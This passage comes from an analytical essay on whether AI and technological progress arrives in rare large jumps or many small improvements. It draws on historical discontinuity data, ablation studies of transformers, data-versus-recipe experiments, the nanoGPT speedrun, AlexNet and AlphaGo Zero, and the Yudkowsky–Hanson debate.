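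Hanson suggested patents might provide more direct evidence. He asked whether the distribution of patent values varies by topic, and whether the values are more unequal in computer science and AI than in other fields. Measuring patents by their value in money would avoid the problem of rank, because a patent worth a hundred times more would count a hundred times more. But patents leave out trade secrets and most of the unrecorded changes that Tremblay found in the mills, so they would probably understate the contribution of small improvements.

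### Jumps in thirty-eight trends

Citations and patents concern the size of individual advances. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined how often the performance of a technology jumps. It collected 38 historical trends, in areas from bridge spans to book production, looking for ones that seemed likely to contain jumps, and again measured each jump in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 is then a jump of 95 years, because it brings 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years.

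They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to stand out from it. They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 39 were large and only 14 were both large and robust. These 14 came from ten events and affected 12 of the 38 trends.

On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. Among trends with at least one such jump, the average was 38 per cent. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, 14 per cent is probably too high for technology in general. The other 86 per cent includes smaller jumps, and large ones in trends with poor data, as well as small improvements.

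Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any before it
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858
- the second transatlantic cable, in 1866
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
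- the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile, in 1957
- a ceramic superconductor, in 1987

Few of these look like the kind of deep insight Yudkowsky has in mind. As far as Grace can tell, the *Great Eastern* was built because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good, and it lost money for years. She suggests the Paris Gun may have been possible for some time before anyone wanted a weapon that gave up so much accuracy and explosive power for range. She connects only nuclear weapons and the superconductor with a substantial change in basic science.

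Superconductors are perhaps the closest match. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a superconductor around that limit in an unexpected class of materials, and a year later a related material worked at more than 90 kelvin. The first discovery equaled 26 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the second equaled 140. The new class of materials also sped up later growth in the record temperature, from 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7.

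Transatlantic flight shows how gradual improvement can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes took sixteen years to gain the range, and they became much faster in the meantime. The first one to cross was about four times as fast as the best liner, so those years of gradual improvement appeared in the speed record as a single jump.

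The size of some jumps also depends on how researchers extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that fits their growth.

The choice of measure mattered even more. Large jumps, robust or not, appeared in 11 of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six trends in how well a product did its main job. For example, the first Atlantic cable delivered a short message far sooner than a ship, which took over a week. But the cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

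Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, noticed that the first version of a technology is usually terrible and then improves quickly. The first laser's spot was too dim to show up in a photograph for publication. For more than 15 years after the laser was invented, the highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every six months. Before 1945, it had doubled about every ten years. If this pattern is common, much of what people credit to a great invention comes from later improvements, and Christiano is right that crude versions usually give some warning. Korzekwa did not test his patterns systematically, and he estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

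### Does AI belong with these cases?

Enos, Hollander and Tremblay studied industries that were making familiar products more efficiently. Their results are more relevant to how the cost of training a known kind of model falls than to how a new kind of AI would arrive, because none of the three tried to explain how petrol, rayon or paper originated. Tremblay chose paper mills partly because most earlier research had concentrated on breakthroughs and high-tech firms.

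AI Impacts' trends are more varied, but the base rate they suggest depends on the time period considered. About 32 per cent of the trends had a large robust jump at some point. But the trends cover very different lengths of time, and on average each had only about one such jump per thousand years. A starting estimate might therefore be near 32 per cent for AI ever having such a jump, and near 2 per cent for it having one in the next twenty years. Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary technology, since AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to jump.

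Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, jumped more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend. Even AlexNet, the image recognition program that made deep learning famous in 2012, was not that far ahead of the previous two years' trend.

However, a ten-year jump requires a much larger improvement in a fast-moving field. In the century before 1945, the energy in a given weight of conventional explosive rose by about 20 per cent, so another 20 per cent overnight would have been a jump of about a hundred years. If some measure of AI doubles every year, a tenfold improvement overnight is a jump of only about three years, and a ten-year jump would need a thousandfold improvement. AI progress could therefore look smooth by this standard even if it included advances that mattered enormously to developers. Years are still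 a sensible unit for comparing rivals, because they show how long those behind would need to catch up using the old methods.

Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat top professionals, was a large single advance, but thought it no larger than others in 70 years of computing. Korzekwa expects AI to differ in some ways from the usual pattern of technological progress, but still uses that pattern as a starting point.

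Korzekwa considers the atomic bomb the clearest exception to the rule that first versions are terrible. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, and had very little fissile material, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks a multi-billion-dollar government project could likewise produce an AI capability whose first version is already dangerous. AI developers are under similar pressure to hurry, but they can test an idea on a small model for a tiny fraction of the cost of a large one, so they have less reason to skip crude versions.

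## Measuring how much one algorithmic change is worth

Enos had to work out the value of each cracking process from whatever costs the refineries had recorded. AI researchers can measure the value of some past changes by experiment. In an ablation, they remove one component of a model, train the model again and measure how much worse it gets.

Researchers usually express the value of an algorithmic change as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 10²¹ operations to reach some level of error and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²⁰, the gain is four. Adopting the new method is worth as much as four times as many chips. Gains from unrelated changes should multiply, so researchers compare each change's share of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

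### Gains that grow with compute

A single number can measure what an algorithmic change is worth only if the gain is the same at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) let the gain vary with compute. They define it as a function f(C), such that the old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C/f(C).

Whether f grows depends on the scaling laws of the two methods. Suppose the reducible error, the part that more compute can remove, is a·C^(−α) under the old method and b·C^(−β) under the new one. The new method matches the old one when its own compute, C′, satisfies

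b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β), and dividing C by this gives the gain:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If β is larger, the new method's error falls faster and the gain keeps growing.

For example, let α be 0.06 and β be 0.08, so that 1 − α/β is 0.25, and suppose the two methods do equally well with 10¹⁸ operations. With 10,000 times more compute, the old method cuts its reducible error by a factor of 10^(0.06 × 4), or about 1.74. The new method needs only 1,000 times more compute to do the same, because 10^(0.08 × 3) is also about 1.74. At this larger scale, the insight reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten, although a researcher who tested it only with 10¹⁸ operations would have found no gain.

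### Estimates of yearly progress

Most estimates of software progress ignore this possibility and treat the gain as growing with time. Anson Ho collected several in an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, including one from his own 2024 analysis of pre-training, one from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), and others by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of ability.

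| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 analysis | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 times | 2 to 40 times |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Scher's overall guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 times |

The ranges are so wide because the data are poor. One common method measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Its estimates can be badly wrong when only a few models reach that level. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

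The other common method fits a formula to many models at once. Ho's 2024 analysis used this method and assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, its estimate of the growth rate could be up to nine times the true rate.

Ho's own best guess is that software, including post-training, becomes about ten times more efficient each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. But he finds this hard to reconcile with the changes researchers have made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's software about a million times more efficient. Yet both are transformers, and their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho suggests two explanations: the training data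 improved enormously, and a few old ideas became more valuable as developers used more compute.

### Removing a transformer's parts

Gundlach and colleagues tested the second explanation. They replaced one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

| Newer choice | What the component does | Gain over the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | Transforms numbers inside each layer | 1.17 times |
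| Rotary encoding | Marks each token's position in the text | 1.44 times |
| Normalisation before each layer, not after | Keeps the numbers in a stable range | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimiser | Turns measured error into parameter changes | 1.67 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Shrink those changes as training goes on | Less than 1.05 times |

None of these gains reaches a factor of two, and they overlap. When the researchers reversed four of the choices together, they measured a 1.33-fold loss, compared with the 3.55-fold loss they expected from multiplying the separate results. They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading earlier design for language models that reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the transformer would be 21.7 times more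 efficient, but the researchers measured 7.9 times.

The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine may run worse there than it did in a Model T, so the swap could exaggerate how much engines have improved. If they are right, anyone who multiplies the results of single ablations overestimates small improvements. But the combined figure is uncertain too. When the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the four changes together were worth 2.7 times, about double the estimate from the curves.

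### Two changes that supply most of the gain

The next experiment measured how the gain changes with scale. The researchers trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million, then fitted a scaling law to each family. Reducible error fell with compute (C) as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for modern transformers, so the gain from switching to transformers grows roughly as C^0.28. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives an efficiency gain of about 77 times.

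The later refinements to the transformer made little difference to the slope. A transformer without them had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

The second scale-dependent change concerned how to divide additional compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that model and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to Chinchilla's approach, assuming its scaling law is correct. Their formula gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

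They then extended all these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023:

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the scale-independent changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 times | 100% |

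The last group includes a twofold gain, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. So two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed progress. That progress is much more concentrated in a few changes than in Enos's refinery record, where later improvements supplied most of the labour savings.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress consists of long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. But the move to transformers was worth far more in 2023 than in 2017 because training runs had grown. Much of the gain therefore arrived gradually, so the results don't imply that performance itself jumped. The conclusion also rests on only one change of architecture in eleven years, which isn't enough to show how often such changes happen.

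### The same models, measured against different rivals

When an algorithm's gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm it is compared with. Suppose developers discover nothing new for several years and keep training the same mixture-of-experts transformer architecture with the usual yearly increase in compute. Its gain over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at two, so software progress by that comparison is zero. But in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, its gain over LSTMs rises by about 63 per cent a year, because LSTMs become less efficient relative to transformers as scale increases.

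Both figures describe the same models correctly, but it would be a mistake to read the second as a rate of discovery, because researchers in this example have found no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that existing estimates partly reflect this mistake. The compute used for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so a gain that depends on compute would look very much like one that depends on time.

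Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how much this could matter. Using an earlier version of the paper, it finds that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing over time and every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Even the slower rate comes mostly from the switch to transformers.

Scale dependence also makes large insights harder to recognise. An idea that will eventually be worth a factor of 100 may look like a minor improvement in a small-scale experiment, or even make a small model worse. The idea becomes easier to spot as compute grows. Forethought suggests that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would then be so much better than an LSTM that researchers could hardly miss it. Scale therefore also affects how easily rivals can rediscover a secret method.

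### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

By the usual rule of thumb, the largest LSTMs in the experiment used about 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures require extrapolating the curve to more than 100,000 times as many. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

Small errors in the exponents can change the estimate a great deal over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the error measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it, so the claim that progress was concentrated is more secure than the claim about its size.

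Epoch AI's essay uses an earlier version of the paper and gives a gain of over 20,000 times at 10²³ operations. Part of the difference comes from the higher compute level, but the earlier version also put the gain by 2023 at 6,930 times, about twice the figure in the current version.

The LSTM might also perform better if researchers worked on it more. They have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues also left out later variants of the LSTM. Without the transformer, researchers would presumably have kept improving the LSTM, so 352 times probably overstates how much less efficient AI would have been.

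Mixture-of-experts models may be worth more than the paper assumes. Forethought cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both, the gain grows with scale. If the right figure for 2023 were 7 instead of 2, the total gain would rise to about 11,800-fold. The share from replacing LSTMs would fall from 72 to about 63 per cent, and progress would still be concentrated, but in three changes instead of two.

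The study measures only how well models predict text, so it leaves out post-training and changes that make large training runs possible but don't reduce the number of operations. It also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Because every model in the experiments used the same training dataset, they can't test Ho's other explanation, that progress came mostly from better data.

### Better data or better models

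In September 2026 Patel and Han published a test of Patel's earlier argument that models improve mainly because companies supply more and better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a public dataset and a public training recipe, which sets out the model's design and how to train it. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations for each model.

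The recipes ranged from the one used for GPT-2 in 2019 to the one used for OLMo-2, a recent open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators used a trained classifier to select useful text. Prediction error isn't comparable between datasets, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

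At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest was worth 12.0 times more compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth 3.7 times more. The measured gain from both changes together was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. As in the ablations, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which here would be 44 times.

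The dataset result may partly reflect the choice of test. Models trained on The Pile, a large dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because their tests consist mostly of questions in ordinary English, and training on patents helps little with those. A test of legal knowledge might rank the datasets differently.

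*measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a post by a co-author of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, expresses doubt that higher-quality text accounts for most progress. OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-2 on the same text many times. Training once on each document in a larger dataset might have been much more efficient, even with text of the same quality. The post's guess is that quality alone improved efficiency by two to four times.

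This objection applies better to the real GPT-2 than to Patel and Han's experiment. At about twenty tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, a training run of 10¹⁹ operations uses about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so the experiment required little repetition, and most of the 12-fold gain probably came from the text itself.

The gain may not hold at larger scales. Patel and Han think small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. However, Patel and Han also think the 3.7 figure understates the value of better recipes, because much research on models went into keeping very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't measure.

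Their results make recent progress look like it came in smaller steps than Gundlach and colleagues' results do, since no recipe since 2019 brought a gain close to the transformer's. But they compared whole datasets, so the 12-fold gain could have come from hundreds of small decisions or mostly from one idea, such as using a classifier to choose the text.

### Seventy-seven records

The nanoGPT speedrun separates individual improvements much more finely. It is a public contest to train a language model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible. Everyone uses the same text and eight Nvidia H100 chips, and each new record builds on the code of earlier ones.

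METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified every record up to March 2026 with the help of an AI coding tool. In under two years, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. The average record therefore saved about 4 per cent. Later records also brought small gains. A post by Wang (2026) reports one in June that cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

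METR rated each idea by how original it was. Shallow ideas included updating a software library or adjusting a setting, and moderate ones included adapting a known technique in a way that takes expertise. Together, the shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times faster. The ideas rated as deep or as breakthroughs made it about 1.5 times faster again. On a logarithmic scale, the shallow and moderate ideas produced almost 90 per cent of the speedup.

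In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, one contributor describes sixteen of the changes, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds. One change mixed a little of the previous token into each token, so the model didn't need a more compute-intensive way of looking back one place. Another came from noticing that the program ran faster with 56 or 72 of a certain kind of parameter than with 64. This saved about a second and a half, and the contributor doesn't fully understand why. The contributor had studied language models for about six months, outside a job in another field, and advises testing many ideas quickly instead of trying to guess which are good.

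Much of this progress came from catching up with existing ideas, although it looks like Hanson's picture of innovation. By METR's count, only one of the first twenty records had a central idea that came from the contest itself. Over the whole period, ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. The records also leave out contributors' failed attempts, so they show the combined effect of small improvements but not the work it took to find them.

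### Why small models seem to improve slowly

A 31-fold gain in under two years is more than 6-fold a year, much faster than the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han found for six years of model recipes. Part of the difference arises because the contest began in 2024 with code for a model much like GPT-2, which dates from 2019. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* therefore spreads the gain over the seven years to 2026 and gets about 1.6-fold a year.

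Another calculation gives a similar rate. Willison (2026) reproduces figures showing that training a model as good as the original GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. The cost fell about 600-fold, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but part of that came from cheaper hardware. If hardware accounts for a factor of ten, as *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimates, the remaining 60-fold fall is a factor of about 1.8 a year.

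Even at 1.6 times a year, the speedrun has improved faster than Patel and Han's recipes, which gained 1.24 times a year. Its contributors could tune everything for one model size, one dataset and one target, whereas the published recipes had to work for larger models too. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* also suggests that Gundlach and colleagues missed some innovations. For 2019 to 2023, their experiments predict a gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77 times. If the speedrun is a better guide, the many small improvements were worth more than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

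But small-model rates of around 1.6x a year are far below the 3x to 20x a year in the estimates Ho collected. We would expect this gap if the largest gains appear only with more compute, but it doesn't prove that they do, because some of those estimates also include post-training improvements.

### Few ideas or many, depending on the starting point

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, while unoriginal changes account for almost 90 per cent in the speedrun. These results are compatible because the speedrun starts with a transformer, so its baseline already includes the largest change in the reconstruction. Its fixed model size also leaves little room for the second largest, which concerns how model and data should grow together. For the same reason, the speedrun can't measure most of the value of an insight that becomes more useful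 with scale.

Patel and Han's recipes also start with a transformer, and their models are small. Most of the gain they measured came from data, which the other two studies hold fixed. So all three results could be right if a rare change of architecture supplied most of the efficiency gained at the largest scales since 2012, while ordinary work on data and training supplied most of the gain in small models since 2019.

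This matters for forecasts about a single project. A developer that found only improvements like those in the speedrun would need about fifteen average ones, all kept secret, to double its efficiency. Finding another change as large as the transformer could give it a far larger gain, provided it had enough compute to benefit.

Records set at one model size don't show whether an idea's gain grows with scale. The third record introduced Muon, a new optimiser that developers later adopted for much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, but it measured Muon's effect only on a model of 124 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues found that two older optimisers, AdamW and SGD, have almost the same scaling exponent, which is weak evidence that a better optimiser brings a roughly constant gain across scales.

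## AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero

Before the transformer, people who argued that AI progress comes in sudden leaps usually cited AlexNet, an image recognition program from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. Both did much better than anything before them and relied heavily on ideas that other researchers had already published.

### Old ideas with enough data and computation

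ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010, its organisers ran a yearly contest using about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each test image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet challenge. Its error rate was 16.4 per cent, against 26.2 for the best rival, according to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports 15.3 per cent, but for a version trained on extra images.

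AlexNet's basic design was old. It was a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns at every position in an image, and it learned by backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributes to an error. Researchers had worked on such networks in the 1980s, with disappointing results. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues explained that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

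By 2012 researchers could use both ImageNet, released in 2009, and CUDA, a platform Nvidia announced in 2006 that let programmers use graphics chips for other work. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* concludes that AlexNet needed both to succeed. The AlexNet team trained the network on two gaming chips in five to six days.

The team also made improvements of its own. The network was too big for one chip's memory, so they spread it across two. This let them double the number of pattern detectors in some layers and cut the error by 1.2 percentage points. Balancing the outputs of neighbouring detectors cut it by another 1.2 points, and a change in how the network summarised small regions of the image cut it by 0.3. If these gains can be added together, they account for fewer than three of the ten points by which AlexNet won.

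Other techniques made such a large network possible. Each artificial neuron used a simpler function, taken from earlier work, that made training several times faster. Dropout, which randomly switches off half the neurons in some layers during training, kept the network from memorising its examples. It's therefore hard to find one large insight behind AlexNet. It resembles the imaginary AI that can do almost nothing until its twentieth part is in place, except that the last parts to arrive included a dataset and faster chips.

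### A short trend and a faster one

The winning error rates cover the years before and after AlexNet. Those from 2014 onwards come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's error rate at about 5 per cent.

| Year | Winning error rate | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
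| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |

*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* shows how AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in the year before AlexNet, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points the next year. At the earlier rate, that cut would have taken almost four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead. The lead is four years if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is measured by the reciprocal.

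But the trend is based on only two contests. If the 2011 winner had had an error rate of 27.2 per cent instead of 25.8, AlexNet would have been 13 years ahead of the trend on the logarithmic measure. The finding is therefore weak evidence that AlexNet was a modest advance.

The ImageNet winners in 2014 and 2015 each cut the error by a larger share than AlexNet had, so AlexNet looks more like the start of faster progress than an isolated jump. Progress in superconductors also sped up after 1986. Much of the value of AlexNet's approach came from other people's improvements to it.

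Rivals caught up within a year. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and most used deep convolutional networks. At least eight teams beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4 per cent, and two of them, including the winner, listed only one contributor. The University of Amsterdam's team cut its error rate from 29.6 per cent in 2012 to 14.3 per cent. Copying was easy because the Toronto team had published its GPU code and anyone could buy the chips.

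Christiano's argument from competition does not fit this case very well. Image recognition was already an active field, but most researchers thought vision systems had to be carefully designed by hand. Around that time, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. So an approach that most of the field dismissed leapt past the mainstream one, though it didn't give its inventors a lasting lead.

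### Learning Go without human games

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built several strong Go programs before AlphaGo Zero. One version of AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, and a stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top players in January 2017. These versions all learned first from human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero started by playing at random.

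Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it improved. A neural network looks at a position and produces p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a prediction of who will win. The program then searches through possible continuations, spending more time on the moves that look promising. The search produces a better set of move probabilities, π, which the program uses to choose its move. At the end of the game it records the result, z, as 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

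(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the network for predicting the wrong winner, and the second for rating moves differently from the search. The third discourages large parameters (θ), and c sets how strongly. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better examples to learn from. The training procedure never changes, so this loop is not recursive self-improvement in the sense of the 2008 debate.

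AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger version trained for 40 days over 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

DeepMind had removed the human games, the hand-designed descriptions of positions, and the usual rule that stops Go programs from filling in their own safe spaces. It kept the rules of Go, a scoring method, the grid layout of the board, and the equivalence of rotated and reflected positions. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences, then preferred others that were previously unknown. It learned about "ladders" only much later in training, although human beginners learn this kind of capture early.

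### Evidence for Yudkowsky's picture

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood it, Hanson expected accumulated human knowledge to slow AI down, yet DeepMind had "entirely discarded" centuries of Go knowledge and got a better player. Hanson also expected AI to need components from many companies, which would stop a single laboratory from getting far ahead, but AlphaGo Zero was simpler than that. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously challenging a professional to being far better than any human, without any self-improvement.

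Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not general AI and that Go, unlike most real problems, lets a program practise entirely against itself. But he said he would have lost money betting against such fast progress, because reality had been more extreme than his position.

DeepMind's ratings help separate the effect of removing human knowledge from the effect of the new design. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent wins about 75 per cent of games.

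| Program | Learned from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master used the new learning algorithm and network design, but was first trained on human games and kept the hand-designed features. About 77 per cent of the gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero therefore came before the program stopped using human knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because the programs may also have differed in how long they trained. It supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture, but suggests that discarding human knowledge contributed less to the improvement than he implies.

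AlphaGo Zero's gain also came from more than one idea. Silver and colleagues found that switching to a residual network, the design that had won the ImageNet contest in 2015, added over 600 rating points. Using one network instead of two to choose moves and predict the winner added around another 600. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's later discussion, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating AlphaGo's jump. He asked whether neural networks would cause a noticeable jump in a graph of chess programs' strength over time.

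Hanson replied in 2017 that computer science had already produced many simple, general tools, such as fast sorting and linear regression, that beat people at particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He expected systems as broad as the whole economy to need complicated combinations of such tools, so he considered another one weak evidence about whether a single team could outgrow everyone else.

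### How much one large advance should change an estimate

Yudkowsky had asked on a podcast what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Besides proposing the citation test, Hanson replied that one large advance should barely change anyone's estimate of how advances are distributed, just as one huge earthquake or terrorist attack should barely change estimates of how common such events are. He said two in a row would be stronger evidence.

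We can test the argument with two versions of the power law. In one, the exponent a is 1.5 and small advances supply most of the progress. In the other, a is 1.1 and large advances supply a greater share. The chance that an advance is at least k times the median size is ½·k⁻ᵃ. For an advance at least 100 times the median, this is 1 in 2,000 when a is 1.5 and about 1 in 317 when a is 1.1.

If we had picked AlphaGo Zero at random from all advances, its size would favour the lumpier distribution by a factor of 6.3. People noticed it because it was impressive, though, so we should ask how likely a whole field is to produce at least one advance this large. The table assumes a field with 1,000 advances. Its last two columns show how confident someone should be that a is 1.1 after seeing such an advance, if they started at 50 or 10 per cent and 1.5 was the only alternative.

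| Advances at least 100 times the median | Chance if a = 1.5 | Chance if a = 1.1 | Confidence, from 50% | Confidence, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or more | 39% | 96% | 71% | 21% |
| Two or more | 9% | 82% | 90% | 50% |

Hanson is right that a second large advance adds a lot, and that a confident sceptic should remain sceptical after the first. But the first should move someone who started out unsure from 50 to 71 per cent, which is more than a slight change.

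These results depend on how many advances the field has had and how large the biggest was. With 10,000 advances, both distributions almost guarantee at least one this large, so seeing one is practically no evidence for either. If the field had 1,000 advances and the largest was 10,000 times the median, even the person who started at 10 per cent should end up at about 81 per cent. Hanson's comparison works well for earthquakes because long records show their frequency and size. Nobody has a similar record of AI advances, and it is unclear how large AlphaGo Zero was compared with the median.

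AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which might look like the two large advances that Hanson asked for, were not independent. AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, a later kind of convolutional network, so part of its strength came from the line of research that AlexNet had made popular. One of Hanson's readers counted AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth success of neural networks, after image recognition and Atari games, and saw the start of a pattern. The pattern could also mean that one large insight, deep learning, was gradually producing results in one field after another.

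### Who could copy AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky suggested two reasons why others might be unable to build AlphaGo Zero. Google had its own specialised chips (TPUs), and DeepMind had unusual expertise in making existing ideas work. DeepMind had published its method, but other researchers didn't have its code or trained networks.

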